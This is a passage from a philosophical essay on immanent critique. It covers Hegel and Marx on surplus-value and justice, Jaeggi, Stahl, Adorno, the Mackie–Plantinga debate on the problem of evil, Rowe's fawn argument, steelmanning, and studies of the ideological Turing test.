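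Hegel wanted the critic not only to find a contradiction in Spinoza's system but also to show that thought has to pass through Spinoza's standpoint, and how that standpoint then leads beyond itself. On this view, Spinoza's only error is his claim to have reached the highest standpoint, and the true system contains his as a part.

Hegel's own attempt starts from substance as a power that produces effects. A cause is a cause only if it has an effect, so it depends on whatever it acts on. The thing it acts on becomes active in turn, so each depends on the other to be what it is. Hegel concludes that what looked like blind necessity is a whole that determines itself. He calls this freedom and finds it in the self-conscious "I", so the Spinozist's own premise leads to the free self that the critics had merely asserted.

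A Spinozist could object to Hegel's argument quite early. In it, substance divides into an active and a passive substance, while Spinoza argued that there cannot be two substances. Hegel would answer that the one substance divides itself, but a reader who can't find this in Spinoza may feel that Hegel added the premise himself.

Scholars call the idea behind this argument determinate negation. Hegel complains that Plato's dialectic uses assertions to refute themselves and leaves nothing behind. He thinks a contradiction destroys only the "particular content" of a view, so the result has its own content and is richer than the view it replaces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hegel's Dialectics* quotes his remark that a sceptic who ends with emptiness can only wait for the next view and throw it into the same abyss.

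People do learn from how something fails. An engineer who finds that a bridge collapsed because its deck was too heavy for its cables knows more than that the design was bad. But she could build a lighter deck or use thicker cables, and she can't tell from the collapse which to choose. Hegel needs each failure to have one definite successor. The councillor could resolve his inconsistency by giving up either his rule or his grant, which illustrates how seldom an inconsistency determines what should come next.

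De Boer's *Hegel's Conception of Immanent Critique* also casts doubt on whether Hegel always took his standards from the people he criticised. It draws on an 1802 essay in which Hegel says that a critic should judge each philosophy by the idea of philosophy it contains. De Boer finds two demands hidden in that idea, that a philosophy should form a system and that it should reconcile oppositions such as inner and outer. The first came from Kant and Fichte. The Romantic writer Friedrich Schlegel deliberately published his philosophy in fragments, and he could have replied that he had never wanted a system. De Boer concludes that Hegel's standard is partly internal and partly external to the views he criticises.

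### What a society is committed to

Marx adopted this ambition but applied it to a different object. Stahl quotes an early letter in which Marx promises to develop new principles out of the ones the world already has, rather than confront it with new doctrines and demand that it kneel.

Socrates could get Polus to commit himself by questioning him, but a critic cannot question a society and has to decide whose words count. Marx relied on the law of contract, which treated buyers and sellers as equals, and on the political economists who explained and defended the market. In *Capital Volume One*, he calls the market where workers and employers meet an Eden where "Freedom, Equality, Property and Bentham" rule. Both sides are free because they make the contract of their own will, and equal because they exchange things of equal value. Property rules because each trades only what he owns. Jeremy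 Bentham, the English utilitarian, stands for each side's pursuit of its own interest.

Marx mocks the description but assumes for his argument that it is accurate. The employer in his account does not cheat, and pays the full price of everything he buys. The worker is free "in the double sense" that he may sell his capacity to work and that he has nothing else to sell. He owns no workshop or materials, and could not feed himself while he made something for the market. He must also sell his capacity to work for a limited time only, since a man who sold all his working time at once would be a slave.

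### Three shillings for twelve hours

Marx has to explain how the employer can make a profit if everyone pays full price. His answer depends on the difference between labour, which is the work itself, and labour-power, which is a person's capacity to work. He says that only labour-power is for sale.

Marx holds that the value of any commodity depends on the labour-time that society normally needs to produce it. The value of labour-power is therefore the value of the food, clothing and other goods that a worker and his family need, and Marx allows that custom partly decides what they need. He supposes that a day's worth of these goods takes six hours to produce, and that six hours' labour has a value of three shillings. Three shillings is then the full price of a day's labour-power.

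In six hours, the worker spins ten pounds of cotton, worth ten shillings, into ten pounds of yarn, and wears out two shillings' worth of spindle. His labour adds three shillings, so the yarn is worth fifteen shillings, exactly what the employer paid out. Marx imagines the employer astonished and demanding a reward for his abstinence, for his service to society, and finally for his own work as a supervisor. Marx mocks this last claim by having the manager try not to smile at it.

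But the employer has bought the use of the worker's labour-power for a whole day, and a working day has twelve hours.

| | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 10s | 20s |
| Wear of the spindle | 2s | 4s |
| Day's labour-power | 3s | 3s |
| Employer's total cost | 15s | 27s |
| Value of the yarn | 15s | 30s |
| Surplus | 0 | 3s |

When the output of yarn doubles, the cost of cotton and spindle doubles too, but the wage stays the same. By midday the worker has added value equal to his wage, and the value he adds in the afternoon goes to the employer. Marx calls this surplus-value.

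Nobody has broken the rules of exchange. A buyer of oil may burn it, and the dealer can't complain about how much light it gives. In the same way, the employer paid for a day's labour-power and used it for a day. Marx says the employer is lucky to find a commodity that produces more value than it costs, but that this luck is "by no means an injury" to the worker who sold it.

### How equal exchange turns into its opposite

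The employer started with his own money, so his profit may look harmless so far. In a later chapter of *Capital*, Marx asks where the money for later rounds of production comes from. The chapter includes a section on how the laws of property become laws of capitalist appropriation.

Marx starts with a capital of £10,000 that brings in a surplus of £2,000. If the owner invests the surplus at the same rate, it brings in £400, and investing that brings in £80. The economists said that the original £10,000 came from the owner's own labour and that of his forefathers. Marx grants this for the moment, though later in the book he argues that the first capitals owed a great deal to conquest and to driving peasants off the land. Even if the economists are right about the £10,000, the £2,000 comes from labour that the owner did not pay for. When he spends it on wages, he buys this year's labour with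 the product of last year's unpaid labour.

The original sum matters less and less over time. At 20 per cent a year, with everything reinvested, £10,000 grows to £20,736 in four years, so more than half of the capital is then accumulated surplus. Marx concludes that the rules of property have turned into their opposite. Ownership at first seemed to rest on a person's own work, but it comes to give capitalists a right to the product of other people's unpaid labour and to prevent workers from owning what they make.

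A defender of property can reply that he never held the simple rule that people own what they make. John Locke gave the most famous argument that labour creates property, and in the same passage he treats the turf his servant cut as his own property. If hired labour belongs to the person who hires it, the £2,000 was the owner's from the beginning, and so is whatever he earns with it. Locke's rule may be a bad one, but someone who holds it can keep the surplus without contradicting himself.

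Marx acknowledges a limit to his argument in the same chapter, where he says that each separate exchange still conforms to the law of exchange. Comparing the whole class of owners with the whole class of workers gives a different result, but he admits that this means applying standards foreign to the exchange of commodities. His admission makes it harder to present the chapter as a critique of the market purely by its own standards.

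### Without the labour theory of value

The figures in the spinning example work only if labour determines value. This was partly common ground when Marx was writing. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the previous generation, had held a version of the theory, and Marx thought he was drawing out consequences that Ricardo's followers had missed. Marx also believed the theory himself, so he was not arguing from a premise he rejected.

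The common ground did not last long. In 1871, four years after the first volume of *Capital* appeared, W. S. Jevons published a book arguing that value depends on usefulness to the buyer. Most economists since then have explained prices by supply and demand, with labour as only one cost among others. They can accept Marx's arithmetic and still deny that the worker created the three shillings of surplus. For them, the example shows what Ricardo's followers had to admit, but not whether it is true.

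The philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to defend the charge of exploitation in *The Labor Theory of Value and the Concept of Exploitation* (1979). He argued that it doesn't matter whether workers create value, because they certainly create the thing that has value. They spin the yarn, and the owner gets part of what it is worth without having to spin any. This is simpler than Marx's argument and probably closer to what angers people about profit. But the owner supplied the spindle, so the critic has to explain why owning it doesn't entitle him to a share. The explanation might start with how he came to own it, or with why the worker has none. Either way, the critic needs a view about who should own the means of production, and the owner may not share that view.

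Marx's remark about the worker's double freedom also survives, because it doesn't depend on any theory of prices. Someone who must find an employer by Saturday or go hungry signs the contract voluntarily in the legal sense, since nobody has threatened him. If a defender of the market values free contracts because they let people live as they choose, he has some reason to be troubled by this. If by freedom he means only the absence of force and fraud, he can reply that the contract met his standard. The argument works on people who hold the broader idea of freedom, and many who praise the free market seem to hold it when they explain why freedom is worth having.

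### Does Marx think the wage contract is just?

The sentence about good luck and injury started a long dispute. Marx's German word for injury, *Unrecht*, can also mean injustice, and in *The Marxian Critique of Justice* (1972) the American philosopher Allen Wood read the sentence literally. Wood argued that for Marx, justice means conformity to the way a society organises production. Under capitalism, the wage contract is just because it fits that system, while slavery and fraud are unjust because they conflict with it. Wood could also point out that Marx impatiently asked socialists who demanded a "fair" distribution whether the existing one was not the only fair distribution on the existing basis of production. On this reading, Marx condemns capitalism because it keeps people in servitude and wastes their lives, and he regards the language of justice as part of what needs explaining.

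Ziyad Husami disagreed in *Marx on Distributive Justice* (1978). He pointed out that Marx repeatedly calls surplus-value robbery and theft, terms that do not fit a just transaction. He thought Wood had confused Marx's explanation of where ideas of justice come from with Marx's own judgement. A society may contain several ideas of justice, and a worker can judge the wage contract by one that his employer rejects. Husami found two such ideas in Marx's notes on the programme of the German socialists. In the early stage of a communist society people receive goods according to their work, and in a later stage according to their needs.

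Wood has the stronger argument about what the rules of exchange require. Marx says twice in a few pages that nobody has violated them. But he says so in a chapter full of jokes at the employer's expense, where he writes that "the trick has at last succeeded" and quotes Pangloss, Voltaire's foolish optimist, on the best of all possible worlds. It would be rash to conclude from this passage that Marx thought the arrangement fair.

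Neither Wood's reading nor Husami's supports the popular summary that capitalism breaks its own standard of justice. If Wood is right, capitalism meets its standard, and Marx objects that the standard permits too much. If Husami is right, capitalism breaks a standard that workers or communists hold, so the criticism is external for employers. The popular summary fits best where Marx describes cheating, such as employers stealing minutes from their workers' meal breaks.

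### When the norm itself has to change

Wood's reading leaves room for criticism that does more than show that someone has broken a rule. The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, in *Critique of Forms of Life* (2018 in English), distinguishes internal criticism from a stronger form, immanent critique. An internal critic argues that a practice falls short of norms its members accept, and asks them to live up to those norms. For example, an employer who docks a meal break has broken the contract, and he corrects this by paying for the time. An immanent critic argues that a practice cannot fully realise its own norms however conscientiously people follow them, so both the practice and the norms have to change.

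Marx's chapter on the working day contains a good example of the second kind, although it begins like the first. He imagines a worker telling his employer that he could work for thirty years, or 10,950 days, at a reasonable pace, so his daily wage is 1/10,950 of the value of his labour-power. If the employer works him so hard that he is worn out in ten years, the employer uses up 1/3,650 of that value each day and pays for only a third of what he takes. The worker asks only for the value of his commodity. Marx notes that the committee of London builders who struck for a nine-hour day in 1860–61 had argued much the same.

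The employer can answer that he bought a day's labour-power and, like any other buyer, wants as much use from it as he can get. Marx says the law of exchange supports the worker's claim and the employer's equally, and that between equal rights force decides. The norm of equal exchange doesn't determine how long a working day should be. When Parliament limited factory hours, it had to add a rule about how much of a person's life an employer may buy, and so changed what counted as a fair contract.

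This argument doesn't depend on the labour theory of value, since it needs only the premise that the wage assumed a normal working life. It also shows that a norm fails to do what people rely on it to do. But it doesn't determine what should replace the norm. Parliament could have chosen eight hours or eleven, or left the matter to trade unions. Stahl makes a similar complaint about Marx in general. In his view, Marx can show that capitalist practices are inconsistent and must somehow be overcome, but not that they should change in one particular way.

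Jaeggi answers that a change counts as progress if it solves the problem that brought down the old arrangement, and if people can understand it as something they have learned. This is a more modest version of Hegel's idea of a definite successor, because several solutions may pass the test. However, the builders and their employers would have disagreed about what the problem was, since for the builders it was exhaustion and for the employers it was probably the strike.

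Stahl is more concerned with what it means for a norm to exist in a practice when nobody has stated it. He holds that a community has a norm when its members recognise one another's right to criticise anyone who departs from it, even if they can't put the norm into words. Workers on a building site may never have discussed how fast a man should lay bricks, but they will criticise a newcomer who makes the rest look slow, and he will usually accept their right to do so. A critic can learn what a group is committed to by watching whom its members reproach and which reproaches they accept. He may then find norms that conflict with the group's official account of itself, or with each other.

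### Did Hegel, Marx and Adorno share one method?

In the usual history of immanent critique, Hegel invented it, Marx developed it, and the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists that included Theodor Adorno, refined it. Finlayson (2014), in *Hegel, Adorno and the origins of immanent criticism*, calls this the Continuity Thesis and rejects it. Among other things, he questions whether Hegel's dialectic is a form of immanent criticism, and whether Adorno practised immanent criticism and accepted the name.

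There are good reasons for his doubt. Hegel never called his own method immanent critique, as de Boer notes. He thought that a view develops into its successor by its own logic, and that the critic mostly has to watch. Marx thought that social practices are divided between groups with opposing interests, and that a critic has to explain the contradictions he finds. He compared bad critics of the Prussian constitution with people who attack the doctrine of the Trinity by pointing out that one is not three. A true critic, he said, would show how the doctrine arose in the human mind. But explaining how a doctrine arose is different from showing that it contradicts itself, and a theologian could accept the whole explanation and still believe in the Trinity.

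Adorno is harder to place, because in an essay on cultural criticism he refused to choose between attacking a culture from outside and measuring it against its own norms. He did measure exchange against its own norms, however. In *Negative Dialectics* (1966) he says that critics of exchange want to see the ideal of free and fair exchange realised, that so far this ideal has only been a pretext, and that realising it would take us beyond exchange. This is immanent critique in the strong sense, applied to the same norm that Marx examined. But Adorno was far less hopeful than Marx about who might bring the change about. According to Stahl, he thought that modern society promises people a self-directed life but is built so that they can't have one.

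*Adorno, Hegel and dialectic*, an article from the same journal issue as Finlayson's, finds more unity, arguing that Adorno's mixed remarks about Hegel form a coherent whole and that he follows Hegel's dialectic when he describes how enlightenment turns back into myth. The two articles may be less opposed than they look, since Adorno could have learned from Hegel how an idea turns into its opposite without sharing Hegel's confidence that something better follows. A success for one of the three thinkers therefore lends little support to the others. For example, Hegel's argument against Spinoza could work without supporting Marx's argument about wages.

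### A society that is cruel and consistent

Suppose a society keeps slaves, declares that slaves count for nothing, and treats them accordingly. Its members live up to their own norms, so an internal critic cannot fault them, as Stahl grants.

The political theorist Michael Walzer offers some hope that such societies are rare. He argues that norms always serve to justify power, so they have to make a society look better than it is, and a critic can then hold the rulers to that description. American slavery seems to support his argument. In an 1852 speech, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, measured it against the Declaration of Independence, and white listeners who revered the Declaration had no comfortable reply.

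Some slaveholders resolved the inconsistency between slavery and equality by rejecting equality. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, said that the founders had been wrong to believe in the equality of races and that the new government rested on the opposite idea. He gave up the better of the two commitments, which immanent critique does not rule out. Stephens no longer accepted the premise of arguments that relied on the Declaration of Independence, so his opponents had to say why the founders were right.

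Two other replies look for norms that are harder to give up. Hegel describes a master who wants his slave to recognise him as a superior, but can't value recognition from someone he regards as a thing. Slavery defeats its own purpose if the master wants this recognition. But a planter may keep slaves to produce sugar, and get all the respect he needs from other planters. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that anyone who seriously tries to reach agreement by argument has already accepted certain norms, such as not excluding an argument without considering it. This resembles Aristotle's case against people who deny the principle of non-contradiction, and it has a similar limit, because the norms bind the slaveholder only while he is arguing, and he does not need to argue with his slaves. Stahl also observes that Habermas leaves it largely unclear how such formal norms can support more specific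 criticism.

The objection is especially awkward for Stahl's own theory. He imagines a community that officially believes in equality between men and women, but where men treat women badly and nobody reproaches them. By his account, the norm in the community's practice is discrimination, and the official belief departs from it. The members therefore seem to have a reason to endorse discrimination openly. Stahl accepts this, but says that the reason is very weak and that much better reasons, such as moral ones, outweigh it. He adds that immanent critique was meant only to find what is promising in a practice, not to deal with badly distorted practices.

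If that answer is right, a critic cannot always do without external criticism, because the moral reasons that outweigh the community's norm do not come from that norm. If she needs such reasons in the worst cases, it is hard to see why she should avoid them in milder ones, except that people listen more readily to standards they already hold.

The example of the slave society also assumes that the masters' norms are those of the whole society, but the slaves belong to it too. If they hide a runaway and would never forgive a slave who betrayed him, they have a norm in Stahl's sense, and it is as much a part of that society as the masters' law. A critic who appeals to this norm is using a standard from within the society. But the masters have never accepted it, so she still has to convince them that it is right.

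## Mackie, Plantinga and the difference from steelmanning

Marx had to work out what a whole society was committed to, whereas the philosopher J. L. Mackie criticised people who publish their commitments in creeds. In *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955), he argued that theists, who believe in an all-powerful and wholly good God, contradict themselves when they admit that the world contains evil.

Earlier critics had mostly attacked the proofs of God's existence. Mackie thought a believer could accept this criticism and say that he knew of God in some other way. A contradiction is more serious, because he then has to believe something that he can disprove from his other beliefs.

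### Three beliefs and two links

Mackie starts with three beliefs that he thinks are essential to most theology:

1. God is omnipotent.
2. God is wholly good.
3. Evil exists.

None of these is the denial of another, so Mackie adds two principles to connect them:

4. A good thing always eliminates evil as far as it can.
5. There are no limits to what an omnipotent thing can do.

Premises 1 and 5 imply that God can eliminate all evil, and premises 2 and 4 imply that he eliminates as much as he can. So there should be no evil, which contradicts premise 3.

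Mackie complains that theologians sometimes answer, "Well, can you solve the problem yourself?" He has no problem to solve, since he doesn't believe in such a God. Nor does he have to believe in objective evil, because his argument requires only that theists do, just as the resident could use the councillor's rule while thinking it silly. He argued against objective moral values in 1946, and he opened his best-known book on ethics, in 1977, by denying that there are any. Some defenders of religion think these views leave him no right to bring up evil, but he would need the third belief to be true only if he went on to conclude from the evil in the world that God does not exist.

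### Why the links matter

Suppose a woman believes that her brother is in Leeds and that he is watching the cup final from the stands. If the final is in Cardiff, at least one of those beliefs is false, but she has contradicted herself only if she also believes that the final is in Cardiff. A critic who supplies that fact himself shows only that she is mistaken. He may still rely on the principle that nobody can be in two cities at once, even if she has never thought about it, because that principle could not have been false.

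Mackie's links must likewise be either necessary truths or things that theists accept. The American philosopher Plantinga, in his 1965 essay *The Free Will Defence*, requires necessary truths, which is the right standard for showing that the three beliefs alone are inconsistent. A critic who argues from commitments doesn't need the links to be necessary, because a theist who accepts all five statements contradicts himself either way. But that theist can withdraw a link, and he loses little by doing so if it was never part of his creed. If the links are necessary, he has to give up one of the three beliefs.

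Both links are open to challenge as stated. Most theists deny that God could make a round square but still consider him omnipotent. Mackie knows this, and for most of the article he assumes only that an omnipotent being can do whatever is logically possible.

The fourth statement fails for a different reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Problem of Evil* gives the example of a Mrs Jones, who is not a bad mother for letting someone hurt her baby daughter with a polio injection. A good person may permit an evil if she can't get some greater good without it. An omnipotent mother could protect her daughter without the injection, so the dispute depends on whether there are any goods that even an omnipotent being could not have without evil.

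Sympathy seems to require some evil, since it needs somebody who suffers, and so does courage, which needs danger. Mackie calls pain a first-order evil, and sympathy and heroism second-order goods. He lets the theist say that these goods outweigh the pain. But there are also second-order evils, such as cruelty and cowardice, and a good God would presumably want to eliminate those most of all. If the theist justifies cruelty by some third-order good, there will probably be a third-order evil to justify too, and so on without end.

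Theists usually stop the series at free will. They say that people who choose freely, and sometimes badly, are better than automata that always behave well, and that people are to blame for their own cruelty. Mackie replies that if a man can freely choose the good once, there is no contradiction in his freely choosing it every time. God could therefore have made people who always freely do right, and a good God would have preferred them to the people we know.

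### A story that need not be true

A critic shows that statements are inconsistent by deriving a contradiction from them. A defender can show that they are consistent by describing one possible situation in which they would all be true, without proving that any of them is true.

Suppose the council's annual report states that the council has never given money to a private club and that it paid for the golf club's new roof. The resident calls this a contradiction. The town clerk can answer that the council might own the clubhouse, let it to the golfers and be responsible for repairs, in which case both statements would be true. If the golfers turn out to own the building, the report contains a false statement, but the clerk was still right that the two statements could have been true together.

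Plantinga states the method generally. To show that P is consistent with Q, find a third statement R that meets two conditions:

- P and R can be true together.
- If P and R are both true, Q must be true.

Plantinga objects that Mackie seems to assume God can create any logically possible state of affairs. This is too strong, because it is logically possible for there to be people whom God did not create, and God cannot create those. So a world of free and faultless people may be possible without God being able to create it.

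Plantinga also finds an ambiguity in the claim that God could create free people "such that" they always do right. If it means that God makes them do right, they are not free in Plantinga's sense, because he holds that nothing determines a free choice in advance. If it means that God creates free people who happen to always do right, this is possible, but whether it happens is up to them.

Plantinga's example is a man called Smith, who is free to do a certain wrong action, such as taking a bribe. Suppose that Smith would take the bribe if God left him free. God can create Smith and leave him free, in which case Smith will take it, or God can stop him, in which case Smith has not freely refused it. So God cannot bring it about that Smith freely refuses the bribe, even though his freely refusing it involves no contradiction.

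The key step in the defence is the claim that everyone God could have created might be like Smith. Each of them, if God created him and left him free, would do at least one wrong thing. With some of Plantinga's steps combined, the proof has three statements:

- **P:** God is omnipotent, omniscient and wholly good.
- **R:** God creates some free persons, and every free person he could create would do at least one wrong thing.
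- **Q:** God creates persons who do wrong.

P and R together imply Q. If P and R can both be true, then P and Q can both be true, which means a good and omnipotent God is consistent with wrongdoing. Plantinga adds that God would have a reason to create such people, because a world with free people who do more good than evil is better than one with no free people.

R can serve this purpose even if it is wildly improbable. Plantinga relies on this when he suggests that Satan and other fallen spirits might cause earthquakes and disease, which human choices do not explain. The British philosopher Antony Flew had said that anyone who proposes this needs independent evidence for it. Plantinga answers that a theist who only wants to rebut a charge of contradiction need not think the story "probable or even true".

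Philosophers call a reply of this kind a defence. A theodicy is more ambitious because it tries to give God's actual reasons for permitting evil, so a theodicy that appealed to Satan would need some support for the claim that he exists.

### Did Plantinga refute Mackie?

Many philosophers think so. Adams (1985), in *Plantinga on the Problem of Evil*, credits Plantinga with solving the problem in its abstract form, which asks whether God is consistent with any evil at all. But Graham Oppy says in *Arguments from Moral Evil* that the defence contains an inconsistency nobody had noticed, that its metaphysical assumptions are indefensible, and that its moral assumptions are open to serious question.

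One of the disputed assumptions concerns freedom. Flew held that a person can act freely even if earlier causes determined his choice, as long as he could have acted differently if he had chosen to. On this view, God could have arranged the causes so that everybody freely did right. Plantinga regards the disagreement as merely verbal, and he offers to let Flew keep the word "free" and to call undetermined actions "unfettered" instead.

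It is more than verbal, because Plantinga now has to say that unfettered action is valuable enough to justify the cruelty that comes with it. Flew might see nothing valuable in it beyond the freedom he already believes in. Plantinga can't reply that it is at least possibly valuable enough, because most people who believe in objective values think that basic truths about them could not have been otherwise. If so, unfettered action justifies the cruelty either in every possible situation or in none. So although the defence can invent its facts about Smith, its premise about the value of his freedom has to be true.

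The key step is also open to doubt. We can easily imagine that any particular person would go wrong at least once, but it doesn't follow that everyone might. In a lottery that must have a winner, any given ticket might lose, but they can't all lose. Similarly, perhaps the people God could have created had to include someone who would always freely do right. Daniel Howard-Snyder and John O'Leary-Hawthorne argued in 1998 that we have no more reason to think Plantinga's story possible than to think it impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats conceiving of something without contradiction as a sufficient guide to its possibility, which is a generous rule for claims about every person who could ever have existed. If Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne are right, Plantinga has not proved that theism is consistent, though Mackie has not proved that it is inconsistent either.

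Bradley objects that in Plantinga's story God is unable to prevent evil only because of God's own plans for the world. Plantinga can partly accept this, since he himself says that God could have avoided moral evil by creating no free persons. The argument then depends again on whether their freedom was worth the moral evil.

In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), Mackie gave up his 1955 claim to have proved a contradiction, conceding that evil does not show the main beliefs of theists to be inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an admission that Plantinga had succeeded, but Plantinga's defence was apparently not the reason. Mackie makes the concession because the defence he is discussing keeps our ordinary view of how good and evil are opposed, which sounds more like the defence from sympathy and courage. Later in the book he rejects Plantinga's version, because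 he cannot see how, before creating any people, an omnipotent God could be limited by facts about what they would freely do.

Some critics still look for a contradiction, and they now take more care over their linking premises. *A Logical Argument from Evil*, for example, explicitly presents one premise as a necessary truth: nothing that exists necessarily, or that necessarily exists alongside God, is evil.

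### Rowe's fawn

Most of the discussion has moved to evidential arguments, which aim to show that the evil in the world makes God's existence less likely. The best known comes from a 1979 article by the American philosopher William Rowe. He describes a fawn caught in a forest fire started by lightning. The fawn is horribly burned and lies in agony for several days before it dies. As far as anyone can tell, its suffering does no good at all.

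Rowe's argument concerns three statements:

- **G:** There is an omnipotent, omniscient and wholly good God.
- **W:** Such a God would prevent any intense suffering that he could prevent without losing a greater good or allowing something just as bad.
- **S:** Some suffering, such as the fawn's, is of this pointless kind.

These cannot all be true. Rowe expected most theists to accept W, and he argued for S by saying that nobody can think of a good that required the fawn to suffer. But S is not a necessary truth and no creed contains it, so a theist can reject it without giving up anything he has said. According to Gale, Plantinga answers the evidential challenge in roughly this way, arguing that human beings know too little to judge the evils they see.

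Rowe himself described another reply, in which a theist who is confident that God exists runs the argument backwards and concludes from G and W that S is false. Since the three statements cannot all be true, the probabilities he gives to each being false must add up to at least 1. If he is 0.95 confident of each of G and W, his doubts about them total 0.1, so he must doubt S by at least 0.9. This position is coherent. Someone with no settled view about God may find S 0.9 likely and W 0.95 likely. His doubts about them total 0.15, so he must doubt G by at least 0.85.

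The same argument can therefore give an undecided listener a strong reason to reject G without changing a convinced theist's mind. Mackie asked whether theists' beliefs are consistent with one another, so he could take his premises from theists. Rowe wanted to know whether God exists, so he had to add a premise that he himself was prepared to defend.

### Repairing a view before criticising it

A critic of theism also has to decide how far to improve theists' claims before attacking them. If a believer says that God can do anything, and the critic objects that God can't make a round square, the critic has refuted only a careless wording. Mackie repaired the claim by allowing that omnipotence covers only what is logically possible, and most theists would accept that this is what they meant all along.

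Other repairs change the view. In *When Bad Things Happen to Good People* (1981), Rabbi Harold Kushner says that God knows about our suffering and feels for us but cannot prevent it. Mackie lists limits on God's power among the adequate solutions, because the problem does not arise for someone who accepts them. A critic who attributes Kushner's view to all theists, because he finds it the most defensible form of theism, will therefore find no contradiction. He may still ask why anyone should worship a God who is unable to help, but an orthodox believer can reply that the question does not apply to the God he believes in. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, in *The Problem of Evil* (2005), regards "a less than omnipotent God" as a contradiction in terms.

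In steelmanning, the critic decides what counts as the view and may replace any part he thinks indefensible, whereas in immanent critique the person who holds the view decides. The immanent critic may therefore clarify the wording but not change the commitments, and he can ask the holder whether a repair is acceptable.

If the holder does accept the repair, the critic can hold him to it from then on. Mackie suspected that thinkers who restrict God's power when they discuss evil go back to thinking of it as unlimited in other contexts. A believer might accept the repair during an argument, saying that God never interferes with free choices, but later pray for God to change a tyrant's mind.

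Plantinga also did some steelmanning. After answering Mackie's argument as he understood it, he admitted to a feeling that "there is something to Mackie's argument" and spent several pages constructing stronger versions, using ideas Mackie had never discussed, such as sets of possible persons and which of them God could create. He had good reason to do this, because Mackie needed only one argument that worked, and if Plantinga had answered only the version Mackie gave, somebody could still have produced a better one.

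### Rapoport's rules and the ideological Turing test

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended a procedure that combines repair with the holder's consent. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he gives four rules and credits them to Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist who had studied how to make debates less hostile:

1. Restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that he thanks you and wishes he had put it that way himself.
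2. List the points on which you agree, especially if they are not widely accepted.
3. Mention anything you have learned from him.
4. Only then say a word of criticism.

The first rule allows the critic to improve on his opponent's wording, but the opponent has to recognise the result as his own view. An orthodox theist would not accept Kushner's God as a restatement of his position. The second rule helps the critic find common ground. The third is more about manners. Dennett thought that following the rules would make an opponent more willing to listen.

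In a 2011 blog post at Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of how well people understand their opponents. He was answering a claim by another economist, Paul Krugman, that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. In Caplan's ideological Turing test, a person tries to pass for a believer in a view he rejects, much as a computer in the original Turing test tries to pass for a human being.

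Caplan, a libertarian, suggested joining a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He added that a fair contest should compare similar people, such as one side's intellectuals with the other's, rather than an economist with a television host.

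He also thinks the results are evidence about who is right. If people who can explain a position well still disagree with it, he counts that against the position, and if nearly everyone who understands it comes to agree, he counts that in its favour. This is reasonable up to a point, but the evidence is hard to interpret because people who already find a view attractive are more likely to make the effort to understand it, and they would have agreed with it anyway.

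Passing the test differs from steelmanning. If most people who hold a view give a bad reason for it, an impostor should give that reason too, because arguing much better than everyone else may attract suspicion.

### How well people do it

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) tried a version of the idea on three British disputes, over Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. They asked 600 people to write three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. A reason written by an opponent of a view passed if someone who held the view rated it at least as high as the average rating that holders gave one another's reasons, rounded to the nearest point.

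| Topic | Side the writers were really on | Share of their imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Veganism | Vegans | 71% |
| Veganism | Non-vegans | 71% |
| Brexit | Leavers | 64% |
| Brexit | Remainers | 66% |
| Vaccines | Against | 54% |
| Vaccines | For | 54% |

Brand and colleagues also used a fixed standard, under which an imitation passed only if someone who held the imitated view chose "agree" or "strongly agree". By that standard, only 32 per cent of the vegans' imitations passed, against 71 per cent of the non-vegans'. The gap came from how non-vegans rated reasons, not from the vegans' skill at imitation. Non-vegans were lukewarm even about reasons that other non-vegans had given for eating meat, so an accurate imitation could not score well with them.

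People who had read more about a topic, or had discussed it more often with opponents, did no better on the main measure. Those who passed tended to think better of their opponents, but the size of the difference depended on the standard for passing. On veganism, under the fixed standard, 70 per cent of those who passed denied that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44 per cent of those who failed. Under the relative standard, the figures were 58 and 56 per cent.

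These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than Caplan's. The raters said whether they agreed with a reason, not whether its author seemed sincere, and they could not ask follow-up questions. The researchers also removed insults and put everything into the first person. One participant had described people who refuse vaccines as "idiots" who expect to become magnetic. The raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." In Caplan's chat room, the original wording would have immediately shown that its author was pretending.

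An American study came closer to his design by having Democrats and Republicans judge whether statements were genuine. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports that both parties can pass, and that Democrats could not tell real Democrats from pretenders.

Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* describes an older, less flattering experiment, published by Dawes and colleagues in 1972, in which hawks and doves wrote statements for each other's side. Hawks rejected 16 of the doves' 40 imitations as too extreme, but also 11 of 40 statements by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the hawks' 40 imitations and 8 of 40 statements by fellow doves. So the doves exaggerated somewhat and the hawks hardly at all. Some writers may have exaggerated because an extreme opponent is easier to attack. Bet On It notes that a well-designed ideological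 Turing test gives writers the opposite incentive, because a caricature won't pass as genuine.

### When to steelman

The best reason to steelman is that a bad argument for a claim does not make the claim false. Someone who wants to know whether God exists learns little from catching a careless believer in a contradiction, because a more careful believer may have avoided it. Steelmanning also protects critics from their own bias. Most of us notice the other side's weak arguments more easily than its strong ones, and having to build a strong one is a useful discipline even if it changes nothing.

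Steelmanning has drawbacks, though. A critic judges which version of a view is strongest by his own standards, so he tends to make the view more like his own. An atheist who thinks that evil rules out omnipotence will naturally regard Kushner's God as an improvement. The opponent may find this condescending, and he still has no answer to what he believes. Steelmanning can also shield people in power from scrutiny. If a minister defends a law with a bad reason and a commentator supplies a better one, voters may never find out that the minister had no good reason of his own.

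Refuting the strongest version of a position also does not always refute the others. Mackie's argument does not apply to Kushner's God, who is limited. Someone could object instead that a limited God does not deserve worship, but that objection does not apply to the orthodox God, who has no limits.

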